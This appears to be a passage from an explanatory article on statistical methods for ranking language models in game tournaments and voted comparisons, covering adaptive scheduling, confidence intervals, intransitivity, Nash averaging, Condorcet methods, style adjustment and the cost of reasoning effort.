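Cutting the tournament from 384,200 games to 147,015 saved 61.7%. The saving ranged from 50.5% in bargaining to 72.7% in Four in a Row.

A counting error slightly inflated the total saving. In the two team games, the scheduler counted each play as four results, which overstated the confidence of its results and stopped some pairs too early. In simulations of Word Association, counting each play once reduced the share of confident pairs in the wrong order from 1.68% to 0.26%. The saving across the other eight games, which didn't have this error, was 61.9%.

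Skipping games is only useful if the ranking stays accurate. Plomecka and colleagues couldn't check this directly because nobody had played the skipped games, so they took an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 scheduled games, and replayed it 200 times with the recorded games in different orders. Each time, the scheduler requested games from the record until it met its stopping condition. It used 1,462 games on average, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.9965 with the full tournament's, where 1 means an identical order.

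Spreading the same number of games evenly over all pairs gave a figure nearly as high, 0.9926. The scheduler's advantage is clearer among close models. For pairs within 40 points of each other, its order matched the full tournament's 75% of the time, compared with 61% for the even schedule. It also found the same top five as the full tournament every time, while the even schedule did so 54.5% of the time.

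The scheduler estimated the size of the leads no better than the even schedule did. Its ratings were typically 36 points away from those of the full tournament, compared with 34 for the even schedule. It also usually ranked the full tournament's runner-up first, but the full tournament had separated the top two by only 7 points, with an interval from −62 to 67, so either could have been the better player.

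Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that the cubic rule and the targets are heuristics, not derived from a power calculation or a formal theory of optimal design. They checked the method against a full record only for chess. The evidence justifies using the scheduler to rank models with fewer games, but it doesn't show that the targets are the best ones.

### Comparing ways to choose games and rank agents

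Researchers call the general problem active evaluation. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) define it as a series of rounds. In each round, an algorithm chooses a task and two agents, receives their scores and updates its ranking. They judge algorithms by the ranking error averaged over all rounds, because a good algorithm gets close to the true ranking early and stays there.

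For someone interested in the best k of m agents, the error in one round is

α × (share of the top k missed) + (1 − α) × (share of pairs among the true top k in the wrong order),

where α = (m − k)/(m − 1). If only the winner matters, α is 1 and the error depends only on whether the algorithm identified it. If the whole ranking matters, α is 0 and only the order counts.

In *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024), Lanctot and colleagues compared Elo with other methods on simulated data and on results from eight agents at 57 Atari video games. Each agent plays Atari alone, so the agent with the higher score on a game counts as the winner. Elo did consistently well. A newer method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, adjusts ratings to reduce a smoothed count of the pairs that the ranking puts in the wrong order. Its advantage is that it will rank first any agent that beats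 every other agent in a majority of comparisons, which the researchers point out Elo may not do.

On the Atari data, the average error for the top three was 0.019 for Soft Condorcet Optimization and 0.033 for Elo. This comparison probably favours Soft Condorcet Optimization. Atari has no known true ranking, so Lanctot and colleagues measured error against the ranking that disagreed least with those from the individual games, and Soft Condorcet Optimization is designed to find nearly the same ranking.

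Averaging the scores had the lowest error in some simulations but the highest on Atari, at 0.242. A method that works on artificial data may therefore fail on real games. The study also provides little evidence about schedulers like Game Arena's, because most of the algorithms chose both tasks and agents at random. Lanctot and colleagues leave a fuller test of adaptive choices to future work.

### Overlapping intervals

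Readers often compare two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. This is a poor test, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is statistically significant.

In the ranking of 39 models, GPT-6.1 Sol has 278.4 points (interval 271.6 to 285.2) and Gemini 3.8 Flash has 266.1 (interval 259.3 to 272.8). These intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference between the two scores excludes zero. The lead is 12.3 points, and the interval for a difference between neighbours in this ranking is about 10 points either way on average, so the interval for this lead runs from roughly 2 to 22 points.

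The difference between two ratings can be significant even when their intervals overlap, because independent errors partly cancel. If each rating has a margin of h, the difference has a margin of √2 × h, or about 1.4h, but the intervals stop overlapping only when the lead exceeds 2h. Leads between 1.4h and 2h are therefore significant despite the overlap. Requiring a gap between the intervals is like testing at about the 0.6% level instead of 5%.

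The errors in ratings from the same pool aren't fully independent, but the bootstrap can allow for this. The organiser subtracts one model's rating from the other's in each resample and takes the middle 95% of the differences.

### Many comparisons at once

A 5% error rate applies to one comparison, but readers of a leaderboard can make hundreds. Suppose ten equal models play a round robin with 40 games per pair and no draws. Chance alone would put the first and last about 53 points apart on average. For a pair chosen beforehand, a lead of about 48 points would be significant. An organiser who applies that threshold to the top and bottom models will wrongly find a significant difference about 60% of the time.

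Plomecka and colleagues kept mirrored games together and could separate 693 of their 741 pairs of models. If all the models had been equal, about 37 pairs would have looked separated by chance, so most of the 693 differences must be real.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter. It divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of even one false finding in the whole table below 5%. With 741 pairs, a lead has to exceed about 4 standard errors instead of 1.96, so the average lead required grows from about 10 points to 20. In the published ratings, about 630 pairs are still that far apart.

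The pairs that no longer pass are mostly close together in the ranking, and these are often the ones readers care about. GPT-6.1 Sol's 12-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, no longer passes. A reader who decided to compare those two models before seeing any results could still count the lead as significant, but one who found it by searching the table for interesting gaps should wait for more games.

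## What happens to ratings when models differ in style?

The methods so far assume that each model has one overall level of strength, and that its rating gets closer to that level as it plays more games. But a model can do well against one kind of opponent and badly against another. More games then give a more precise estimate of how often each model beats each opponent, but a single rating per model may still describe those results poorly.

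### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose three agents play a rock, paper, scissors tournament in which one always plays rock, one always plays paper, and one always plays scissors. Each agent wins every game against one opponent and loses every game against the other, so all three score 50%. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives them equal ratings, which imply a 50% chance of winning any game, even though the result of every pairing is certain. Playing more games would narrow the confidence intervals on the ratings but would not improve the predictions.

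A cycle like this, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, is called intransitivity. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a condition for ratings to describe a set of results exactly. When each win rate is converted into a rating lead, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C must equal A's lead over C, for any three agents.

In the earlier example with three models, the mismatch was only 20 points, with a standard error of about 150. If three agents each beat the next one in the cycle 75% of the time, the mismatch would be 573 points, and no set of ratings could come close to fitting the results.

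### Adding copies

Ratings can also change even if no player changes how it plays. If a second scissors player joins the tournament, rock beats two of its three opponents and paper loses to two of its three. Refitting the ratings puts rock 92 points above the scissors players and paper 92 points below them. These ratings give rock a 74% chance of beating paper, although paper still wins every game against rock. With ten scissors players, rock's lead over paper would be about 770 points.

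Pools of language models rarely contain exact copies, but they do contain closely related models. The 39-model pool of Plomecka and colleagues includes Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash. If those four share a weakness, any opponent that can exploit it has an advantage against all four. This may partly explain why GPT-5.5 lost 27 points when the pool grew, though nobody has tested this.

### Matches won and chips won

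Game Arena's poker tournament shows how much a result can depend on the opponent. Each pair of the ten models played 20,000 hands. GPT-5 mini finished last, losing 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report that it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which finished eighth. If a match is one 100-hand episode, each pair played 200 matches, and the 95% interval for that win rate is about 58% to 72%. GPT-5 mini also won 55% of its matches against Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which could easily be luck, and lost its other seven pairings by wide margins.

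The models' habits may explain this. GPT-5 mini raised 98% of the time when it had the chance to open the betting. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the most cautious player, folded its big blind to 44% of opening raises. At those rates, GPT-5 mini would collect more than 20 big blinds per 100 hands uncontested. That could win many short matches, even for a player that handles large pots badly. The same habit would earn much less against GPT-5.2, which folded its big blind only 8% of the time.

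A ranking that puts GPT-5 mini last predicts the wrong winner for this pairing, but the upset alone does not make a cycle. To complete one, Gemini 3 Pro Preview would have to beat one of the seven models that beat GPT-5 mini.

Grok 4 finished third, winning 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands, but it had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. o3 won only slightly more chips but lost only one pairing, to GPT-5.2. Counting matches ignores the size of each win, while counting chips lets a few large wins outweigh many small losses. For example, a player that loses 65 matches by 20 big blinds each and wins 35 by 100 each finishes 2,200 big blinds ahead despite its losing record.

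Much of Grok 4's profit probably came from one opponent. Each model played about the same number of hands against every other, so Grok 4's average of 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands means that its results against the nine other models add up to about 244. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most one-sided result in the tournament. Given how widely Grok 4's results varied, that win rate suggests an average gain of very roughly 300 big blinds per 100 hands against GPT-5 mini. If so, Grok 4 lost money overall against the other eight models.

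The chip standings therefore depend heavily on which models are playing. GPT-5 mini's losses equaled 68% of the combined winnings of the six profitable models. Without GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 would probably still have come first, because it beat all nine opponents, but the order of the other models could have been quite different.

Chips are the better measure of what the models were trying to do, because they were instructed to maximise expected winnings. But one very weak opponent can't distort the standings as much when matches are counted instead. The ten-game ranking of Plomecka and colleagues counts only who finished ahead after 100 hands, although they describe the aim of the game as winning the most chips in the long run. A model could therefore lose rating points by taking good risks in pursuit of that aim.

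### Giving each agent more than one number

Balduzzi and colleagues propose multidimensional Elo, which adds a description of style to each rating. In its simplest form, each agent has a rating r and two style numbers, a and b. The predicted log-odds that agent i beats agent j, meaning the natural logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, are

r_i − r_j + a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j.

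The last two terms depend on how the two styles combine, and their sum changes sign if i and j swap places. The formula can describe rock, paper, scissors if the three players have equal ratings and their values of a and b, treated as coordinates, place them evenly around a circle. Each player then has the same advantage over the next.

Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on published results for eight Go programs, three of which formed a cycle. The three were Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a network that judges positions (the value network) and the other using a network that suggests moves (the policy network).

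| Pairing | Observed win rate | Elo prediction | With two style numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gives the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while the extended version gets all three right. Some improvement was inevitable, though, because the extended version has up to 24 numbers to fit only 28 pairings among the eight programs. A better test would be to predict results left out of the fit.

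The extra numbers also take more games to estimate, and they don't produce a ranking. That still requires sorting the agents by r, which is an average over the pool and so still changes when someone adds copies of an agent.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' other proposal, Nash averaging, does deal with copies. It replaces the average over all opponents with an average over a chosen mixture of them.

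Suppose two people each enter one agent in a contest. Both know every head-to-head win rate, but neither knows which agent the other will pick. Each can choose at random, with any probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, neither person can do better by changing only their own probabilities. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads probability most evenly across the agents. An agent's rating is its average log-odds of beating an opponent drawn with those probabilities.

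In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium gives each player a probability of one third, and all three have a rating of zero. If a second scissors player joins, the two scissors players split their third equally, and every rating stays at zero. An organiser can therefore include every available agent without duplicates affecting the ratings.

One of the method's drawbacks is that it can ignore most of the data. GPT-5.2 beat every opponent at poker, so if the payoffs came from match wins, both people would always pick it. Every other model's rating would then depend only on its matches against GPT-5.2. The other 36 of the 45 pairings (about 720,000 hands), including GPT-5 mini's upset, would have no effect on the ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 would have equal ratings because each won 42% of its matches against GPT-5.2, although o3 won far more chips overall.

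Ratings can also jump when an agent's strength changes only slightly. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents in a cycle, in which A gradually becomes stronger. As long as C remains a slight favourite against A, all three agents have a rating of zero. Once A becomes the slight favourite, it beats both opponents and receives all the probability. B's rating then falls at once by the equivalent of about 260 Elo points. In a real tournament with 40 games per pair, luck alone could decide whether A or C appears to be the favourite.

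Ties at the top also result partly from the method itself, which gives the same rating to every agent with a positive probability in the equilibrium. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, the human baseline tied for first. They took this as a sign that programs had not yet surpassed people at Atari. The tie does show that humans were still best at some games that mattered to the equilibrium, but not that humans and the best programs were equally good overall.

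Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited by the quality of the pool of agents and tasks, and that it takes control away from the user. Someone who wants to know how an agent performs against ordinary opponents may have no use for a rating against the hardest possible mixture of opponents.

### Redundant questions

Repeated questions cause a similar problem in votes on models' answers. If many visitors ask much the same thing, a model that handles that request badly loses many votes for one weakness. Nash averaging can't be applied directly because a vote involves two models and a prompt, and *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that the method works only for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

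In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) rate models using a game with three players. The "king" and the "rebel" each choose a model, and the prompt player chooses a prompt. The king and the rebel each gain when their own model gives the better answer. The prompt player gains when one answer is clearly better than the other, whichever side wins. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching from its equilibrium strategy to that model.

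To test this, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge 17 models' answers to 500 prompts. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. By the time they had added 250 copies, it had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even with 500 added. The test therefore confirmed that the equilibrium method ignores copies. The result is poor evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model, because Gemini was also the judge, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

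Without the added prompts, the set of questions was reasonably varied, and the equilibrium rankings were close to those from Elo, the simpler method. A few models moved one or two places.

A simulation suggests that the choice of rating could matter more over time. Liu and colleagues added a series of imaginary models, each built to get the highest possible rating. With Elo, the models increasingly specialised in whichever skill was most common in the prompts, while with equilibrium ratings they improved across a range of skills. The effect is probably weaker in practice, because real developers have goals other than a leaderboard.

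The calculation requires many judgements. The test used eight for every prompt and pair of models, or about 544,000 in total. Liu and colleagues say the method can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware, but would be difficult to scale further. The ranking also depends on the type of equilibrium used. One type ranked the top three models separately, while another tied them. The guarantee covers only exact copies, although in the researchers' tests the rankings changed gradually when the copies were only similar.

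There is also a reasonable objection to ignoring repeated questions. If thousands of people ask for help with emails, that may be what people want from a model. Liu and colleagues note that this is the view in voting theory, since an election that ignored identical votes from different people would defeat its own purpose. Their method makes more sense when questions repeat because of who happened to visit the site, or because someone is trying to manipulate the ranking.

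### Rating Werewolf players by role

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use a version of this method for Werewolf, a game in which two of the eight players are secretly werewolves. The others are villagers, including a Seer and a Doctor. Each night, the werewolves choose a player to eliminate, the Seer can learn one player's role, and the Doctor can protect one player. Each day, everyone votes on whom to expel.

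The sides don't have equal chances. When the organisers had one model play all eight seats under the standard rules, the village won 73% of games. Rule changes reduced this to 57%. A model's raw win rate therefore depends partly on how often it played as a villager.

In the rating method, one player chooses a role and two others each choose a model. The method compares the two models' win rates in that role. The player who chose the role gains when the difference is large, so the ratings give more weight to roles that separate the models. To avoid rewarding differences due to chance, the method replaces each difference with the probability that one model's true win rate is higher.

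The table compares the results with ordinary Elo ratings from the same 31,472 games.

| Model | Game-theoretic rating | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | 0 |

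Elo and the game-theoretic rating put the models in the same order, but the gaps between them differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is close to Claude Opus 4.5 on Elo but well behind it on the game-theoretic rating, possibly because Sonnet did poorly as the Seer. The game-theoretic rating also separates Gemini 3 Flash Preview from GPT-5.2 more clearly than Elo does. Its main benefit here is showing which roles a model plays badly.

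The Werewolf results also show how easily chance can create cycles. The full set of games contained no cycles, because every model had more pairwise wins than losses against every model ranked below it. But when Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 games from this set, the samples averaged about two cycles each. Samples as large as the full set averaged 0.05. An organiser who finds a cycle in a small tournament should therefore check that it still appears after more games before concluding that the models' styles differ.

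### Treating results as votes

Other methods come from voting theory. They treat each game or task as a voter that ranks the agents, and they aim to find the overall ranking that disagrees with the fewest votes.

*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* gives an example with five votes. Two rank the agents A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three votes to two, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the agent that beats each of the others by a majority of votes. But Elo ranks A first, because A also beats B five to zero and so wins seven of its ten comparisons, while C wins only six.

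The order C, A, B agrees with every majority, so there is no cycle here. Elo gives a different order because A's five wins over B count for more than C's narrow victories. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, prove that Elo can fail even in some simple games without cycles. They also found that an alternative rating predicted the results of real games better than Elo did. So the assumption that leads add up can be wrong even when there is a clear order of strength.

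Soft Condorcet Optimization ranks C first. With ratings θ, the smoothed count of mistakes that it minimises is

Σ N(a, b) / (1 + e^((θ_a − θ_b)/τ)),

where N(a, b) is the number of times a finished ahead of b, the sum covers every ordered pair, and τ controls how sharply the formula distinguishes right from wrong. A result that the ranking gets right adds almost nothing to the total, and one that it gets badly wrong adds almost 1.

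Elo minimises a different penalty, which grows without limit as results become more surprising. But Elo ratings predict how often one agent will beat another, while ratings from Soft Condorcet Optimization give only an order. They are also harder to calculate than Elo ratings, because the usual step-by-step search can settle on ratings that aren't the best. On real election and sports data, the search ranked the Condorcet winner first in at least 92% of cases in every group with up to 500 candidates.

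The gain in accuracy may be small. On 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, the researchers fitted rankings to most of the games and tested them on the rest. Of the 21 pairs of players in each game, the new method put an average of 8.10 in the wrong order, compared with 8.34 for Elo. Even this difference slightly overstates the gain, because 8.10 was the new method's lowest average during fitting, and its errors later increased.

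The method is most useful for combining results from games with different scoring systems. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to combine rankings of 16 candidates across 19 games. There are about 21 trillion possible orders of 16 candidates, so checking every one would be impractical.

### The case for a single number

The best-known defence of ordinary ratings is that cycles are less common among strong players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest picturing all the ways to play a game arranged by strength, with the width at each level showing how much cycling there is. The result looks like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, with many ways to play at a mediocre level but few ways to play almost perfectly.

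They tested the idea on nine games, including Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they created about 1,000 players by running search programs at different depths and with different random seeds. They found the Nash equilibrium, set aside the players in it as the top group, and repeated the process with the rest. The groups were largest among players of middling strength and smaller towards the strongest and weakest. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same pattern in chess data, with players grouped by rating.

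Some games, such as Blotto, don't fit the pattern. Blotto players divide their troops between battlefields without seeing the opponent's choice. The groups keep growing as play improves, because some opponent can always beat a predictable player. Czarnecki and colleagues note that theorists designed such games to study strategy, while the games people play for fun tend to reward general skill.

This defence is weaker for language models. The experiments mostly used search programs, which may not differ from one another in the same ways that language models do. Language models are also still far from perfect at many games. The 2025 knockout winner played club-level chess, which is closer to the middle range of skill, where cycles are most common, than to perfect play. If the pattern holds for language models, cycles should become rarer as the models improve.

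Comparing simple ratings with alternatives provides better evidence for them. Plomecka and colleagues re-ranked their 39 models using six other ways of combining results across games. Each kept at least four of the original top five and reordered about 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models. Many of those reordered pairs were probably too close to separate anyway. This agreement supports the overall ranking, but not predictions about particular pairings. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their original method assumes each model has a single underlying strength, and that it gives every game equal weight even if two games test much the same thing.

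Organisers can check that assumption by comparing each pair's actual score with the score the ratings predict. If the ratings predict that a model will score 40% and it scores 65% over 200 games, the gap is about seven standard errors, far too large to be luck. In a large table, some pairs will differ from the prediction by chance, so only large gaps or an unusual number of small ones should cause concern. Publishing the full table of pairwise results also lets readers look up results against the opponent they care about. For most purposes, one rating and that table are more useful than a more complex rating that few readers can interpret.

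### Length and formatting in voted comparisons

When people vote on answers, they tend to prefer longer ones and ones with headings, lists and bold text. Two models that give equally accurate answers could therefore have different ratings because one writes more.

The usual correction adds style to the Bradley–Terry model. For a vote between answers from A and B, the log-odds that A wins become

θ_A − θ_B + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …,

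where θ is a model's strength, each x measures a difference in style between the two answers, and each β shows how much that difference affects votes. The fit estimates the strengths and the β values together. For length, x starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so a 600-word answer against a 200-word one gives 0.5. The analyst then rescales x so that a typical difference counts as 1.

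Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, which is a lead of 70 rating points. If A's answers are longer by a typical amount and the length coefficient β is 0.25, length accounts for about 43 of those points. A's adjusted lead is then 27 points, so we would expect A to win about 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

In August 2024, LMSYS published a Chatbot Arena ranking that controlled for response length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length mattered most, with a coefficient of about 0.25, compared with 0.03 or less for each type of formatting. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena made the adjusted ranking its default in 2025.

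The correction for style works only if style varies at least partly independently of the model. If A always wrote three times as much as B, votes between the two couldn't show whether voters preferred A's content or its length. The analyst would have to estimate the effect of length from votes on other pairs and assume it is the same for every pair. The correction also doesn't account for anything the analyst didn't measure, such as flattery or a friendly tone.

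A more basic objection to the adjustment is that style can be part of quality. An answer may be longer because it covers something the other missed, and a table may be what the visitor needed. The votes don't distinguish the appeal of length itself from the value of the extra content, so the adjustment may penalise a model for being thorough. It could also correct too little for length, if padding that annoys some voters makes length look less attractive than it is to the rest.

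The unadjusted ranking shows which model's answers visitors preferred as written, so it is useful to someone choosing a chatbot for people to use directly. The adjusted ranking estimates which model's answers they would have preferred if the answers had been similar in length and format. That is more useful to a developer who plans to set the length and format anyway.

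## How should a win be read when one side spent more?

A model can win votes by writing longer answers, and it can also win games by thinking for longer. Most current models work through a problem in text before they answer, and customers can control how much they do this by setting the reasoning effort. Higher effort uses more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so it costs more and takes longer. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, gives the example of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that scored 31.4% on one coding benchmark at high effort, with about 50,000 tokens per task, and 34.5% at maximum effort, with about 75,000.

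### An entrant is a model plus a budget

A competitor is a model plus a budget. The budget includes reasoning effort, any limits on tokens or time, preparation before the match, and the number of agents working together. Ten copies of a model can write ten times as much as one in the same time.

A Bradley–Terry fit gives each entrant one number, so a model's rating includes any effect of its budget. Suppose two models play equally well on equal budgets, and each doubling of the budget adds 40 rating points. A model with eight times the other's budget will then lead by 120 points and score about 67%.

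An analyst could add spending to the fit, much as Arena adds style. The log-odds that A beats B would become

θ_A − θ_B + β × log₂(c_A/c_B),

where c is what each side spent and β is the value of one doubling. This only works if some models compete at more than one budget. Game Arena's rankings list each model once, so they can't separate the two effects. The formula also assumes that extra spending helps every model equally.

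Leaving every model at its default setting doesn't equalise budgets either, because developers choose different defaults. According to *Exstill*, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 run at maximum effort unless the customer lowers it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used default settings in their 2026 tournaments, which shows what an ordinary customer would get.

### What more thinking does for the same model

The cleanest way to measure a budget's effect is to change the budget and keep the model the same. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. The model won more of its games at high effort than at medium effort, and its reasoning covered more possible continuations. Because the weights were identical, this is good evidence that the extra thinking caused the improvement.

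*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) measured how many extra tokens such gains took in tic-tac-toe, against an opponent that always played optimally. Between low and high effort, GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves rose from 73% to 88%, and GPT-5 mini's rose from 76% to 92%. Nano used about seven times as many tokens at high effort as at low, and mini about five times as many. Most of the gain came between low and medium effort. Going from medium to high added only about 4 percentage points for each model, which could be chance.

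Some models gain much less from extra reasoning. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested models on marking proofs. Quadrupling Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning quadrupled its cost but left its agreement with the reference marks at 84%. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at its highest setting. The contrast is a good reason to doubt that a single β would suit every model, although marking proofs isn't a game.

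The widest set of comparisons comes from Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which lists some models at several effort levels. Its scores come from about a million sessions in which people gave agents their own tasks, so a gap in the index can't be converted into a win rate. Arena calculates them from signals such as users' approval and corrections, and tool error messages. Costs are medians per task, as of 22 November.

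| Model | Lower effort | Maximum effort | Gain | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,315 for $4.71 (high) | 1,380 for $8.60 | 65 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,244 for $1.55 (high) | 1,329 for $8.38 | 85 | 5.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1,190 for $0.22 (medium) | 1,275 for $1.65 | 85 | 7.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,232 for $0.80 (medium) | 1,241 for $2.13 | 9 | 2.7 |

The effort setting can change which of two models comes out ahead. GPT-6.1 Sol leads GPT-6.1 Terra by 42 points at medium effort but trails it by 34 at maximum effort. The index shows no margins of error, so part of this reversal may be chance.

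The highest effort setting isn't always the best. In an overall ranking from August by Arena (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 12.19% at high effort and 11.95% at maximum effort, although the median cost per task rose from $1.78 to $3.31. On its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which covers agents in unfamiliar interactive environments, ARC Prize likewise notes that gains typically level off as models think for longer.

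### Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Plomecka and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models had nearly equal overall ratings (247 and 243) in the study's pool of 23, but they won different games and thought for different lengths of time.

| Game | Opus wins–draws–Sol wins | Opus reasoning tokens per turn | Sol reasoning tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 4–0–0 | 5,089 | 1,741 |
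| Four in a Row | 8–0–2 | 11,968 | 5,731 |
| Dots and Boxes | 28–0–8 | 11,752 | 4,195 |
| Lines of Action | 14–1–3 | 19,707 | 11,547 |
| Dark Hex | 25–0–15 | 3,553 | 1,180 |
| Coin Game | 7–26–7 | 2,591 | 855 |
| Chess | 0–0–8 | 4,802 | 4,361 |
| Poker | 82–0–118 | 844 | 1,819 |
| Bargaining | 2–12–8 | 968 | 2,043 |

In most of the games it won, each model used roughly two to three times as many reasoning tokens as the other. This correlation doesn't show that the extra thinking caused the wins. A model may think for longer in games it understands well because it sees more moves worth examining. Or its developer may have trained it more on problems of that kind, which could make it both more thorough and more skilful.

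Two of the games don't fit the pattern. Sol won all eight chess games with slightly fewer tokens, and Opus used three times as many tokens in Coin Game but only tied. Some of the other results are weak evidence, because there were only four games of checkers and the 8–2 split of the decisive bargaining games could easily be luck.

The organisers could settle the question by replaying the same pairings with Sol at a higher effort and Opus at a lower one, and seeing whether the results changed.

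Comparisons between models in the same tournament suggest that token use alone doesn't explain much of the difference in ratings. In chess, Claude Fable 5.2 used about 2,200 tokens per turn and is rated 1315, while o3 used nearly 20,000 and is rated 931.

### The cost frontier

A win is stronger evidence of a model's capability when the winner spent less, because a larger budget may itself be the reason for a win. A smaller budget can't be the reason unless too much thinking harmed the loser. In the chess results of Plomecka and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash leads GPT-5.5 by 153 points, which is hard to explain by spending because Gemini cost 1.2 cents per turn and GPT-5.5 cost 40.5 cents.

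The same reasoning can be applied to a whole pool of models. A model is on the cost frontier if no other model is both cheaper and stronger. Six of the 39 models were on it in November 2026.

| Model | Rating | Standardised cost per turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 78 | 0.13¢ |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 119 | 0.23¢ |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 211 | 1.04¢ |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 278 | 2.40¢ |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 7.24¢ |
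| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 27.74¢ |

From the bottom of this table to the top, the rating rises by about 45 points on average with each doubling of cost. Each row is a different model, so this doesn't estimate how much one model would gain if its budget doubled.

Away from the frontier, models that cost more are often rated only slightly higher. Claude Opus 4.7 is only 3 points ahead of Claude Haiku 5.5 but costs 83 times as much. Across all 39 models, the correlation between rating and the logarithm of cost is about 0.43, so cost accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in ratings.

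The cheapest entrant is always on the frontier, however badly it plays, so a place there isn't necessarily a sign of quality. GPT-6 Luna, for example, has the lowest rating in the pool and is on the frontier only because it is the cheapest model.

The frontier also depends on the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found broadly similar frontiers for chess and Werewolf, but a different set of cost-effective models for poker.

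### Averaging costs over different games

The costs in that table combine games with very different prices. Poker took 72.5% of the tournament's spending, so a plain average would mostly show what each model spent on the expensive games. Plomecka and colleagues use a relative cost index instead. For each game, they divide a model's cost per turn by the average cost per turn for that game. They then take the geometric mean of these ratios, which means multiplying the n ratios together and taking the nth root:

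I = exp((1/n) × Σ ln(C_g/C̄_g)),

where C_g is the model's cost in game g and C̄_g is the average cost in that game.

Suppose the pool had only two models and two games. GPT-6 Astra costs 30.67 cents per turn in chess and 9.54 in checkers, while Gemini 4 Carbon costs 15.96 and 18.39. The averages are 23.3 cents for chess and 14.0 for checkers. Dividing each model's cost by the game's average gives Astra ratios of 1.32 in chess and 0.68 in checkers, and the square root of their product is 0.95. Carbon's ratios are 0.68 and 1.32, which also give 0.95. The two models are equally expensive on this index because each costs about twice as much as the other in one game. With a plain average, Astra would cost 20.1 cents and Carbon 17.2, a difference of 17%.

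Across all games, Carbon's index is about twice Astra's. Plomecka and colleagues convert the index to cents by multiplying it by 7.94, the average cost of a turn. Carbon's 27.74 cents is therefore about 3.5 times the typical cost. It isn't the price of a turn in any particular game; Carbon's actual costs ranged from 12 cents in Word Association to 46 cents in Dots and Boxes.

An advantage of the index is that it wouldn't change if the number of poker hands per game doubled, and with it the cost of poker for everyone. For the same reason, it can't be used to predict a bill. Doubling a model's spending on a cheap game raises the index as much as doubling its spending on an expensive one.

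### Counting dollars and counting tokens

Cost depends on how much a model writes and what its developer charges. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 480 three-player matches at ten German-style strategy board games, with 12 entrants built from nine models and four harnesses. To separate the amount written from the price, they drew one frontier of rating against dollars and another of rating against tokens for each game.

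| Entrant (model / harness) | Games on the dollar frontier | Games on the token frontier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol / OpenCode | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna / Codex | 10 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro / DSH | 10 | 2 |
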